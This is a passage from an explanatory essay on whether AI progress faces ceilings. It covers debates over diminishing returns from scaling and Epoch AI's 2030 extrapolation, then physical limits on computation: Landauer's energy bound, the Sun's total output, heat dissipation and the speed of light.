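Epoch AI's *Impact Report 2025* describes the same pattern but concludes that exponentially larger inputs can produce large advances. In a study that Google DeepMind commissioned, Epoch extrapolated the growth of computing, electricity and data to 2030 and judged that developers could probably overcome the bottlenecks.

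The two sides agree on most of the facts. The critics are right that returns diminish relative to computing power, and that progress would slow if the inputs stopped growing. Their case for an early ceiling has held up less well, because the index has risen faster since 2023, when the post seems to have been written. One reader replied at the time that the known relationship between data and performance describes particular algorithms, and that better ones are possible because people learn from far less text. The author answered that evolution may give the brain a head start, which concedes that text is not the only source of ability.

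Whether a steady gain is small also depends on the scale. Elo ratings are logarithmic, so if a program gains 100 points a year, its rating grows linearly while its odds of beating a fixed opponent grow by a factor of 1.8 every year. Both descriptions are equally correct. For the bounding argument, the relevant measure is what the gains allow a machine to do, and a model whose time horizon grows severalfold each year soon takes on different kinds of jobs. On present evidence, steady gains are enough to have large consequences as long as the inputs keep growing.

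### Energy, heat and the speed of light

Computing power can't grow forever. In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer argued that erasing one bit must release at least kT ln 2 of energy as heat, where T is the temperature and k is Boltzmann's constant. At room temperature that is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules. AI chips use roughly 5 × 10⁻¹³ joules for each arithmetic operation, more than a hundred million times as much. Each operation involves many bits, so the room for improvement is smaller than this ratio, but still large.

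Suppose a civilisation captured the Sun's whole output, about 3.8 × 10²⁶ watts, and used only Landauer's minimum energy for each step of a computation. It could do about 1.3 × 10⁴⁷ steps a second. The table compares the largest problems that this civilisation and a machine doing a billion steps a second could each solve in a year.

| Cost | Ordinary machine | The Sun's whole output |
| --- | --- | --- |
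| n² | 180 million | 2 × 10²⁷ |
| n³ | 320,000 | 1.6 × 10¹⁸ |
| 1.307ⁿ | 141 | 469 |
| 2ⁿ | 54 | 181 |

The bounding argument is strongest for exhaustive search, where using all the power of a star would roughly triple the size of formula that one modest machine can handle. For problems solvable in polynomial time, the limit is so remote that it hardly matters. The figures are not an absolute maximum, because colder machines would do better, and reversible computers, which avoid erasing most bits, would too in principle. But even the 10¹²⁰ operations that Seth Lloyd attributes to the history of the universe would be enough for an exhaustive search over only 398 variables.

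Heat also limits how compactly people can build computers. A surface at 27 °C radiates about 460 watts per square metre. Doubling a machine's width, height and depth gives it eight times as many parts producing heat but only four times as much surface to release it. Coolant can carry heat away faster, but it has to release it somewhere.

Light travels 30 centimetres in a billionth of a second, so a processor can send a request and get an answer within that time only from parts of the machine within 15 centimetres. A signal would take almost 17 minutes to cross a computer as wide as the Earth's orbit. Such a computer could do a vast amount of work in parallel, but it would be more like a society exchanging letters than a single quick mind. Beyond the solar system, the delays become years. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* notes that the Sun is one of about 200 billion stars in the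 galaxy, and that even an expanding civilisation would gain access to the others slowly.

None of these limits depends on complexity classes. They apply to addition as much as to 3-SAT, and they would remain if P equalled NP.

The physical ceiling is also very far above the human level. A human brain runs on about 20 watts. At that efficiency, one gigawatt, the output of a large power station, could run the equivalent of 50 million brains. Progress may well stop much earlier because of limits in silicon chips, neural networks or the available data, which *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* lists as possible ceilings. Those are limits of particular technologies, and engineers may find ways past them.
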